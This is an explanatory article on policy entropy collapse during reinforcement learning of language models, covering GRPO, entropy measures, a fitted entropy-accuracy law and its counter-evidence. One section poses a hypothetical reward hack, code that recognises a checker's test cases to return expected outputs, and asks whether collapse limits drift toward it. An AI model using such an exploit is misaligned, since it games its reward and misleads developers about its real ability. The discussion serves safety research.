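# Policy entropy collapse in reinforcement learning for language models, and whether it limits drift toward rare strategies

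## How reinforcement learning changes a language model and what policy entropy measures

Policy entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the randomness of a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Early in this training, a model often starts to put almost all its probability on a single next token (a word or piece of a word) at nearly every point in a response. Most researchers who study the collapse want to know whether it limits how much a model can learn. The collapse also matters for safety because it may affect whether training can make a model rely mainly on a way of earning reward that it would almost never have used before.

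### One training step

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where z(a) is the logit of token a and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token keeps some probability above zero, however low its logit. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so a token at 50% goes to 73% and a token at 1% goes to 2.7%. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it this way, as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability in each context.

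Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the policy by repeating one cycle many times. In each cycle, the training software samples several complete responses, or rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 512 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 4,096 responses per batch. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 256 responses per batch.

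A checking program then scores each response, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In mathematics it typically compares only the final answer with the known one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out that a reward of 1 means the checker accepted the answer but doesn't guarantee that every step was valid.

The software next turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than the average for its prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training algorithm, computes the advantage of a response with reward r by comparing it with the other rollouts of the same prompt:

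A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four rollouts out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6 and the seven failures about −0.4 each, so a lone success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. When all eight score the same, the group provides no training signal, and Cui and colleagues filtered out such prompts. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the decisive step in a proof gets the same credit as the commas around it.

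In the final step, the software updates the model's parameters. For each sampled token, it shifts them in the direction that would make the token more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If each context had its own independent set of logits, a positive advantage would raise the sampled token's logit and lower those of the other tokens. Real networks share parameters across contexts, so an update for a token in one context also changes probabilities in others. Xu and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the logits are independent because an exact calculation is intractable for a large model.

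Many training runs make several updates from one batch. In the standard GRPO setting that Xu and colleagues used, the software divides the 256 responses into smaller groups and makes eight successive updates. The first update uses responses from the current model. The other seven are off-policy, meaning their responses came from a slightly older version of the model.

Clipping limits how far these repeated updates can go. It comes from an earlier algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), and uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the rollout was sampled. With the common setting of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old value. A token at 50% can therefore rise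 to roughly 60% before clipping applies, while a token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%.

Some developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a single response, the penalty is a coefficient times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become. If its probability rises from one in a million to one in ten, the logarithm is about 11.5. Cui and colleagues set the coefficient to zero by default, so their basic runs had no KL penalty.

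Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^k. At s = 0.01, that chance is 1% for one attempt and 47% for 64. Pass@k at large k is therefore a rough test of whether the model can still find uncommon solutions. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that entropy collapse often raises pass@1 above the base model's level while lowering pass@k.

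### Policy entropy

The entropy of a next-token distribution measures how uncertain the next token is. In a given context it is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

summed over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a context in which only two tokens are possible. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats, the most that two options can give. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.056 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy turns it into an effective number of options, which is 2 for the even split and about 1.06 for the lopsided one.

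Policy entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in responses the model generates and over prompts. Most training software logs it. In the GRPO runs of Xu and colleagues, it began at about 0.25 nats per token and soon fell to nearly zero. In the opposite failure, entropy explosion, entropy rises until the outputs are too random to learn from.

Policy entropy barely registers changes in rare options, because a rare option's contribution to entropy shrinks along with its probability. In the two-token case, entropy is about 0.001 nats when one token has a probability of one in ten thousand. Cutting that probability to one in a billion would change entropy by no more than 0.001 nats, which would be invisible on a training curve. The cut still matters, because a long training run will sample a one-in-ten-thousand option but almost certainly not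 a one-in-a-billion option.

### Entropy per token and entropy per response

Even when per-token entropy is near zero, whole responses can still vary a good deal. The entropy of a complete response is the expected sum of its token entropies, so for responses of similar length it is roughly the average per-token entropy times the number of tokens. At 0.018 nats per token, a value chosen for illustration, a 5,000-token response has about 90 nats of entropy, which is as much uncertainty as an equally weighted choice among about 10^39 different responses.

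Those 90 nats need not be spread evenly. About 130 choices between two equally likely tokens would supply all of them, with the other 4,870 tokens fully determined. Some of these choices might decide the course of the solution, while others might decide only between "so" and "therefore". *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes high-entropy positions as often marking critical forks in a line of reasoning, and criticises average entropy because it hides these local signals.

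Yu and colleagues make the distinction exact. Because the checker's verdict depends only on the response, they can split the entropy of a whole response into three parts:

H(response) = H(outcome) + P(success) × H(response given success) + P(failure) × H(response given failure).

H(outcome) is the uncertainty over whether the response will pass the check. The entropy among successful responses with valid reasoning splits further into the variety of solution strategies and the variety of wording and detail within each strategy.

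In that second split, two strategies with shares of 99% and 1% contribute 0.056 nats to the entropy of the entire response, and ten equally common strategies contribute 2.3. The choice of strategy may therefore account for only one or two of the 90 nats, and the rest may come from phrasing, the order of steps, and mistakes. Per-token entropy could fall by half without any change in the mix of strategies, or barely change while one strategy replaced all the others.

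Measurements show that token entropy and final-answer entropy can differ widely. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses, had token entropy below 0.1 on one mathematics benchmark but final-answer entropy above 1.6, equivalent to about five equally likely answers. In some of the trained models that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Invisible Leash*, token entropy was higher than in the base model but final-answer entropy was lower, meaning that the models varied more in how they reached an answer but less in which answer they gave.

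Yu and colleagues examined strategies directly by training models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms and sorting the valid, successful responses by their core method. Every trained model for which they could report a figure used a narrower effective range of correct strategies than the model it started from. They also found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones, so the logged average may fall partly because the model fails less often. They ran each setting only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The narrowing of strategies matters most here because the usual entropy curve cannot distinguish it from a loss of variety in wording.

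### Whether collapse limits drift toward rare strategies

Suppose a model could earn reward on programming tasks by writing code that recognises the checker's test cases and returns the expected outputs. This is an exploit, a strategy that earns reward without doing the intended task. Suppose also that before training the model would do this in one rollout out of a thousand, which makes it a rare strategy. Eight rollouts on a single prompt would have about a 0.8% chance of including the exploit. But if it works on every prompt, a batch of 4,096 rollouts would contain about four instances. These earn reward, so the update makes the exploit slightly more probable, and the next batch tends to contain more instances. If each cycle doubled the odds of the exploit, ten cycles would raise its probability from one in a thousand to about one in two.

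In compounding drift, repeated cycles of sampling, reward and update make an initially improbable strategy steadily more probable. This can happen with honest strategies as well as dishonest ones, including an unusual but better method of proof that developers would welcome.

Entropy collapse might cut the process short. When training concentrates probability on responses that were already common, rare ones appear in fewer rollouts. A strategy that never appears receives no reward, so the update doesn't directly raise its probability. Softmax keeps that probability above zero, but Wu and colleagues observe that correct responses can be so improbable that finite sampling effectively never finds them. The same is true of exploits. Sampling settings can also exclude a token completely at a given position. Yu and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together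 make up 95% of the distribution. Under that rule, a token with 1% probability is never sampled when a single other token has the remaining 99%.

Whether entropy collapse limits drift depends largely on when it happens and which strategy ends up with most of the probability. The exploit may spread before entropy has fallen far. A model that has settled entirely on the exploit also has low entropy, and the collapse then makes the exploit harder to unlearn. Developers may also deliberately keep entropy high so that a model continues learning, which would remove any protection the collapse had offered. Few researchers have tested this question directly. Most of the relevant experiments measure performance on mathematics problems, so their implications for exploits have to be inferred.

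In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) wrote in *'Sock puppets'*, an account of the lectures, that AI systems are learning to game the process that grades them. If entropy collapse reliably stopped drift toward rare exploits, developers would have a safeguard they did not have to design. Otherwise, a strategy too rare to show up in any test before training could become the model's usual way of working.

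## The claim that falling entropy sets a ceiling on performance

If low entropy stops a model from learning, it should stop the model from learning exploits as well as legitimate solutions. The best-known evidence for such a limit comes from ordinary mathematics and coding tasks. In May 2025, Cui and colleagues argued that training raises accuracy by using up entropy, and can barely improve accuracy further once the entropy is gone.

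### The fitted law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, from four families: Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main runs used no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so nothing in the training objective kept entropy from falling.

In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and levelled off. Averaged over the 11 models, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

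The researchers then plotted accuracy against entropy and found that one simple curve fitted each run:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

Here R is accuracy on the held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options per token, accuracy under the formula rises linearly as that number shrinks. At zero entropy only one option remains, so exp(H) equals 1 and accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a.

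Suppose a model starts at 0.25 nats per token, or about 1.28 effective options, and would gain 20 percentage points if its entropy fell to zero. Then a is about 70 points. When entropy reaches 0.05 nats, only 3.6 points of improvement remain. At 0.01 nats only 0.7 remain, so doubling the length of the run from there would add less than a point.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the model and its training data determine in advance how much performance the model gains for the entropy it loses. Two constants, a and b, were enough to fit curves with more than 200 data points. When Cui and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and two other algorithms, all three followed the same curve, which suggests that a better algorithm of this kind would not raise the ceiling. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a and b also changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so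 researchers could in principle use small models to predict the ceiling of a large one.

The researchers also used the law to forecast the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models. They fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps, about 15% of the run, and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding, and for the final score it was 0.5 and 1.9. These errors are small, but there was probably little improvement left to predict. If the Qwen2.5 runs kept to the average pace of all 11 models, more than three-quarters of the improvement had already happened by step 36.

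Cui and colleagues qualified the claim themselves. They noted that other teams had seen different entropy patterns with different starting models or with off-policy data, and they wrote that the law may not be universal. They also made the ceiling conditional on entropy running out. In their view, the limit comes from how entropy behaves in language models and isn't intrinsic to reinforcement learning.

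A close fit between entropy and accuracy can't show whether one drives the other. Both complete nearly the same share of their change by the same step, so each would predict the other even if a third factor moved both. Similarly, a new runner's race times and shoe tread both decrease over a first season, and a two-constant formula would probably link them, but nobody would expect new shoes to make the runner slow again.

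The agreement between algorithms is better evidence than the fit because it suggests that accuracy tracks entropy, not just the number of training steps. Even so, sharpening is an obvious candidate for a third factor that drives both. Petrenko and colleagues describe a common view of this kind of training as sharpening. In this view, a good base model already tends to give its correct answers higher probability than its wrong ones, and training increases the difference. This raises accuracy and lowers entropy at the same time.

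### Runs in which entropy stayed high

Changing entropy and measuring the effect on accuracy can separate the two explanations. Cui and colleagues tried this with several methods. A carefully sized entropy bonus kept entropy stable but did not beat their other baselines. A KL penalty also kept entropy stable, but accuracy fell. Their own method, KL-Cov, restrains the small number of tokens that lower entropy most. It kept entropy more than ten times as high as in the plain GRPO run and raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

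The KL-Cov gains support the idea that entropy collapse was limiting the larger model's performance. But they are hard to reconcile with the fitted law, in which higher entropy always goes with lower accuracy, because the KL-Cov runs had higher entropy and higher accuracy. When the researchers used their methods to set entropy at different levels, they found no relation between the level and performance, and they left open whether a best level exists.

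Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already had extensive training in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems. Before this training, the model's entropy on 1,000 of the training prompts was about 0.37 nats. They added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below that value and grew stronger until entropy recovered.

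Entropy fell at first, then recovered and stayed near its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising anyway. It ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where accuracy rose quickly early on and then leveled off as entropy collapsed.

The law fails badly here if it is taken to give the amount of entropy a model must lose for a given gain in accuracy. A curve of the form that Cui and colleagues proposed can be drawn through the start and end of the collapsed run, using average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. At the entropy of the run with the bonus, that curve predicts an accuracy of about 25%, but the actual accuracy was 45.4%. The model trained with the bonus gained as much accuracy as the collapsed one while losing very little entropy.

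The evidence that high entropy made the model better is much weaker. The run with the bonus scored 34.0% on AIME 2024, against 31.4% for plain GRPO with four updates per batch, a gap of less than one problem out of 30. It did worse on AMC 2023, another competition set, scoring 68.5% against 75.4%. Across all five benchmarks, the two runs were 0.4 points apart.

In their main comparison, Jin and colleagues report results for 19 trained versions of the model, and the spread of entropies among them is very wide. A selection, ordered by entropy:

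| Training run | Entropy after training (nats) | AIME 2024 | Average of five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| Entropy term added to the advantage | 0.017 | 31.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 31.4% | 45.0% |
| Plain GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 28.8% | 44.1% |
| Weight on positive advantages adjusted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 34.4% | 45.7% |
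| Entropy bonus holding entropy near its starting value | 0.309 | 34.0% | 45.4% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 29.8% | 42.7% |

The untrained model averaged 20.4%. All 19 runs more than doubled that, scoring between 42.2% and 45.7%, although the highest entropy was 60 times the lowest. The runs with the highest and lowest entropy scored within half a point of each other. The two best averages came from a run that held entropy near 0.2 and a run whose entropy had collapsed almost completely. KL-Cov had helped in the experiments of Cui and colleagues, but here it scored 43.5%, slightly below plain GRPO, perhaps because the starting model was different.

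Jin and colleagues trained models only on mathematics and found that the correlation between entropy and scores depended on the benchmark. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to +1. It was close to zero for most of the mathematics sets, but +0.42 for AIME 2024 and +0.63 for IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, so higher entropy went with better scores on those two. For LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it was −0.89, so lower entropy went with better scores. A single ceiling mechanism can't produce correlations with opposite signs unless something else affects one of the tasks.

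Yu and colleagues, who compared six algorithms and also measured the narrowing of solution strategies, likewise found no consistent relationship between entropy and performance. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its score on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 48.6% to 61.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.0% to 71.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, KL-Cov scored lower on MATH500, at 68.6%, but had the best average over five benchmarks. They concluded that higher entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for better results. Each setting was run only once, so small differences between the algorithms mean little, but GTPO's large gains at near-zero entropy are hard to attribute to chance.

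*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work that improved performance by training models to minimise entropy, and contrasts it with the common advice to avoid collapse. Sharpening accounts for both findings. If a model's most probable answer is usually right, making that answer more probable helps, at least for a while. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), researchers long regarded collapse as a normal trade-off for higher reward, but later analyses indicate that performance can improve with no drop in entropy.

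### Entropy over the whole run

All of these comparisons use the model's final entropy. Petrenko and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because a model explores throughout training. For example, two runs of 100 steps could both start at 0.3 nats and finish at 0.02, with one collapsing at step 10 and the other at step 90. Summed over all the steps, entropy would be about 5 nats in the first run and about 27 in the second.

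They trained Qwen3 models with several algorithms, repeating each experiment with different random seeds, and compared this running total with test accuracy. One set of experiments used AIME problems, and the other used AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require software tools. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Runs that kept entropy up for longer reached higher accuracy, and the running total was more informative than the final entropy value. Runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps of training had similar accuracy.

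Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, which is a running total and can only grow. Accuracy also tends to grow with training, so late checkpoints will score high on both even if the two are unrelated. The comparison between algorithms avoids this problem and gives a similar result. On AppWorld, runs whose entropy collapsed early did significantly worse than runs whose entropy held steady. But the algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of entropy.

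The relation was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily on problems like those in AIME, so further training mainly sharpened existing solutions, whereas AppWorld required the model to discover how to do things it couldn't yet do. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it would explain why Jin and colleagues, who trained a model already specialised in mathematics on more mathematics, found so little effect.

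A second experiment comes closer to showing a cause. Petrenko and colleagues took the best checkpoint from AIME training and continued training it on AppWorld, then did the same in the opposite order. Models that had kept their entropy learned the second task much better than models that had collapsed under GRPO, which learned it poorly. The pattern held in both orders over three seeds. A final score on the first task would not show this damage to later learning.

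### Search agents and small datasets

By 2026 researchers had reported entropy collapse well beyond the standard mathematics set-up. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it a recurring limitation of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Jin and colleagues found that entropy also fell on coding and instruction-following prompts during mathematics training, though less than on mathematics prompts.

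*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the problem in a 4-billion-parameter search agent that answers questions by querying a collection of documents. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps and learning stalled. Verma examines the rollouts and attributes the stall to the model settling on its habitual queries and first guesses. The responses in each group became alike and earned the same reward, which left the updates with no training signal. The run didn't crash, and the reward curve was flat but looked healthy.

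That 63% fall was smaller than the 90% fall under GRPO on AppWorld, but it coincided with a complete stall. A later version of the same agent also lost entropy, from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats, but Verma reports that it was still improving. Between steps 500 and 750, its accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another. Each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three more correct answers on the first and two on the second. Verma gives the margin of error for a test that size as about 16 points either way.

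What counts as collapse depends on the task and the model, so a developer can't look up a safe entropy value. The "low" point for the later version of this agent was more than three times the first version's starting entropy. Verma warns against comparing entropy between tasks at all, since one group of runs in the book sustained between 2.7 and 3.8 nats while another peaked near 0.8.

Entropy falls more steeply when the training set is small. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, compared training on 32 examples with training on 1,000 in medicine, physics and code. Entropy settled at a much lower level with 32 examples, which they attribute to the model overfitting to a few of its own responses. Scores were also lower. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 49.2% on the medical tests after training on 32 examples and 56.7% after training on 1,000. The gaps were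 smaller in physics (42.6% and 44.6%) and code (47.4% and 51.0%).

They then raised entropy to roughly its level with the larger dataset by mixing in 384 common-sense questions and rewarding responses whose entropy patterns resembled those on the added questions. With the same 32 specialist examples, the model scored 47.0% in physics and 53.4% in code, better than with 1,000 examples without this method. In medicine it reached only 50.8%, recovering about a fifth of the gap to the 1,000-example score. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model recovered even less of the gap in medicine, scoring 44.1% with 32 examples, 46.4% with the same examples and the method, and 63.9% with 1,000 examples.

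The physics and code results suggest that low entropy was part of what limited the model's performance, although the extra questions may have helped independently of entropy. The medical results suggest that the model lacked facts it would have learned from another 968 examples, and keeping entropy high doesn't supply those facts.

Jin and colleagues also found that smaller training sets led to lower entropy, but a model they trained on 616 mathematics problems did about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

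### Whether low entropy causes the ceiling

Low entropy could plausibly stop learning by shrinking the updates. Jin and colleagues show that the push an update gives to a sampled token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. When a model chooses evenly between two tokens, that factor is 0.5. When it gives one of them 99% probability, the factor averages 0.02 over the tokens it samples, so the average push is 25 times weaker. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a more general result, that entropy limits the size of the final gradient when training does nothing to control entropy.

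A weak gradient explains why accuracy stops changing but not the level at which it stops, because the gradient is equally weak whether the model has settled on a right answer or a wrong one. Losing variety doesn't reduce accuracy on problems the model always solves, but on problems it always fails, it can only produce a first success to learn from by trying different answers. The harm from collapse therefore depends on how many problems the model still always fails, and on whether any of them were within its reach to begin with.

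Entropy collapse can also make a model worse at judging when it is wrong, even if its accuracy holds. Jin and colleagues found that training made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers, and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. Pushing entropy down further strengthened this effect, and adding an entropy bonus reduced it.

On standard mathematics benchmarks, falling entropy mostly accompanies the performance ceiling rather than causing it. The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted describes well what happens when nobody intervenes, but models can reach the same accuracy without losing entropy, and raising entropy often improves accuracy little or not at all. The evidence for a causal limit is better where a model has to find behaviour it seldom produces, as in the tool-use tasks in AppWorld, the second round of training on an unfamiliar task, and perhaps the 32-example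 runs in physics and code. Rare strategies, honest or not, belong with these cases, so the ceiling may be real for them. However, the support for this comes from a few experiments with models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, not from the fitted curve.

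## Why entropy falls: the covariance between log-probability and advantage

Entropy falls in almost every training run without measures to prevent it. The usual explanation, based on a short derivation, is that when the tokens that earn better-than-average rewards already have high probability, an update concentrates probability further and lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues give the full derivation, adapting a proof by Liu (2025). It implies that entropy should rise when a rare choice starts to earn reward, so the result also matters for rare strategies.

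### From logits to entropy

Take a single context, and suppose the model has a separate adjustable logit for each token that could come next. A small change in one logit changes the entropy H at the rate

∂H/∂z(a) = −p(a) × (ln p(a) + H).

The probability-weighted average of ln p(a) is −H, so the term in brackets is how far the token's log-probability lies above this average. It is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones, so raising a common token's logit lowers entropy and raising a rare token's logit increases it.

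An update changes many logits at once. If each one moves by a small amount Δz(a), the total effect is

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a) × (ln p(a) + H) × Δz(a) = −Cov(ln p(a), Δz(a)).

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages together. Here, each token is weighted by its probability. Entropy falls if the logits that rise most belong to tokens that were already probable. The approximation ignores terms that depend on the square of the change in the logits, so it holds only for small steps.

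Whether a token counts as common or rare depends on the rest of the distribution. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, show that raising a single logit lowers entropy when the token's probability is above exp(−H), or one divided by the effective number of options. A token at 50% is exactly at this threshold if one other token has the other 50%. If 100 tokens share the other 50% equally, there are effectively 20 options and the threshold is 5%, so raising the logit of the 50% token lowers entropy.

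The remaining step is to work out how far training moves each logit. Under the plain policy gradient, each logit moves in proportion to its effect on expected reward. Raising z(a) increases expected reward at the rate p(a)A(a), where A(a) is the token's advantage. With step size η, this gives

Δz(a) = η p(a) A(a), so ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p(a), p(a) A(a)).

The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes, not by how much the parameters change. This removes the factor p(a):

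Δz(a) = η A(a), so ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p(a), A(a)).

Researchers usually quote the covariance in this second formula, which is exact only for the natural gradient. Cui and colleagues credit the formula to Liu and note that developers rarely use the natural gradient on language models because it takes too long to compute. They still apply the formula to algorithms like PPO, arguing that these also limit how far the distribution can move in one step.

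### An example with two tokens

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.500 nats, and let the step size be 0.1. If the checker rewards only the common token, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for the common token and −0.8 for the rare one. The average advantage is zero, so the covariance is just the average product of log-probability and advantage:

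0.8 × (−0.223) × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1.609) × (−0.8) = 0.222.

Under the natural gradient, entropy falls by 0.1 × 0.222, or 0.022 nats. Under the plain gradient, each logit change is also multiplied by the token's probability, so both changes are smaller and entropy falls by 0.007 nats. If the checker rewards only the rare token, every sign flips and entropy rises by about the same amount.

| Token that earns the reward | Advantages (common, rare) | Covariance | Entropy after a natural-gradient step | Entropy after a plain step |
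|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (80%) | 0.2, −0.8 | 0.222 | 0.478 | 0.493 |
| Rare (20%) | −0.2, 0.8 | −0.222 | 0.522 | 0.507 |

When the common token earns the reward, four-fifths of the covariance comes from the penalty on the rare token and one-fifth from the reward for the common one. So entropy falls mainly because the update makes the unsuccessful rare token even less likely.

If the rare token keeps earning the reward, entropy rises until the two tokens are equally likely, then falls back towards zero as the once-rare token comes to dominate.

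Entropy also falls more slowly over time. If the common token already has 99% of the probability and earns the reward, the same step lowers entropy by 0.0045 nats under the natural gradient and by about 0.0001 nats under the plain gradient. This fits the typical entropy curve, which drops steeply at first and then slowly approaches zero.

### Why the covariance is usually positive

The algebra allows entropy to rise or fall, depending on whether the more probable choices are also the better ones. In a pretrained model they usually are. Jin and colleagues found that before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average probability per token than its incorrect ones.

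Petrenko and colleagues conclude that a model whose confidence already matches the reward will lose entropy even if every update uses fresh samples. An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this conclusion. Entropy collapsed along almost the same curve in standard GRPO, which made eight updates per batch, and in a version that made only one. The single-update version had a learning rate nearly three times as high, which probably made up for some of the missing updates.

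Cui and colleagues sorted prompts by how often the model solved them and found larger covariances on the easy ones. On hard prompts, the model's confident choices are less reliably right, so training reinforces them less. Training would therefore pull the model less strongly away from an unusual method that helps mainly on hard problems than from one used on easy problems.

Cui and colleagues also tracked the covariance over a whole training run of Qwen2.5-7B, with one update per batch and each complete response treated as a single action. At each step, they compared the covariance within each group of responses with the fall in entropy. Both started large and shrank, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. They describe the match as exact, but their evidence is two curves with similar shapes. Many quantities shrink as training stabilizes, so a shared downward trend is weak support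 for a causal formula.

### A few tokens with very large values

At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues subtracted the batch averages from each sampled token's log-probability and advantage, then multiplied the two differences to give the token a score. The covariance is the average of these scores, and it is tiny compared with the most extreme ones.

| Tokens with the highest scores | Mean score |
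|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| Top 50% | 0.152 |
| All tokens | 0.003 |

If the top half averages 0.152 and the whole batch averages 0.003, the bottom half must average about −0.146. Pushes towards lower and higher entropy almost cancel, and the small difference between them drives the collapse. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average of 0.003, so without them the average would be negative. Cui and colleagues designed their Clip-Cov and KL-Cov methods to restrain these few tokens.

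A score as high as 5.65 almost certainly belongs to a rare token in a failed response, such as one with a probability of 0.25% and an advantage of −1. A common token in a correct response can score about 1 at most. The average log-probability is minus the policy entropy and no log-probability can exceed zero, so a common token can be above the average by no more than the policy entropy, which starts at a few tenths of a nat in comparable models. With eight rollouts per prompt, no advantage exceeds about 2.6.

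On this measure, the largest positive contributions come from penalties on unusual tokens in wrong answers, although researchers often summarise the theory as high-probability tokens earning high rewards. Unusual tokens in correct answers make equally large negative contributions. The total is positive because unusual tokens appear more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. An exploit that reliably earned reward would be an exception to that pattern.

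### When tokens share parameters

The derivation assumes that each context has its own independent logits, which isn't true of real networks. A response of several thousand tokens almost never passes through exactly the same contexts as an earlier one. If the logits were independent, an update would change only contexts the model was unlikely to see again, and the logged entropy would barely move. Entropy can collapse across new responses only because an update in one context also sharpens the distribution in others.

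Petrenko and colleagues drop part of the assumption. Their general formula for the expected change in one context is

ΔH ≈ −α × E[A(a) × L(a′) × u(a)·u(a′)].

Here a and a′ are two independent draws from the model's next-token distribution, α is the step size, and L(a′) is the log-probability of a′ minus the average log-probability. The vector u(a) is the direction in parameter space that raises ln p(a) fastest. The dot product u(a)·u(a′) therefore measures how much an update that makes a more probable also makes a′ more probable. With separate logits, the formula reduces to the plain-gradient result above.

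Sharing parameters can change both the size and the direction of the effect on entropy. Suppose the next word could be "so" with probability 60%, "thus" with 20% or "but" with 20%. Raising the logit of "so" by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.026 nats. If "thus" depends on many of the same parameters and its logit also rises by 0.05, entropy falls by only 0.020 nats.

Now suppose that "thus" earns the reward and its logit rises by 0.1. This alone would raise entropy by 0.013 nats. But if the shared parameters also raise the logit of "so" by 0.08, entropy falls by 0.008 nats. Entropy can therefore fall even when a rare token earns the reward, because the update also raises the logit of a similar, more common token.

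The general formula still leaves out the effect of updates in other contexts, which makes it hard to predict how fast entropy will fall. Wang and colleagues argue that the first-order approximation is accurate because learning rates are around one in a million. But if each logit moved by only about a millionth per update, 400 updates would lower entropy by well under 0.01 nats. In Xu and colleagues' standard GRPO run, which used a learning rate of that size, entropy fell by about 0.25 nats over 400 updates (50 steps of eight). The step size in these formulas is better treated as an unknown constant, so they can predict the direction of change but not its speed.

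### Weak correlations and the AdamW optimizer

If the covariance governs entropy as directly as the formulas imply, training steps with a larger covariance should usually show a larger fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues tested this by retraining Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings and comparing the plain-gradient and natural-gradient covariances at each step with the actual fall in entropy. The rank correlations were generally small.

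Jin and colleagues suspect the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The derivation assumes simple gradient descent, in which each parameter moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers typically train language models with AdamW, which adjusts each parameter's step using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. A parameter with a weak but steady gradient can then move as far as one with a strong gradient, so logit changes need not be proportional to advantages. Because the averages include earlier batches, the entropy change at one step also partly reflects rewards from previous steps. Repeating the runs with simple gradient descent would test this hypothesis directly.

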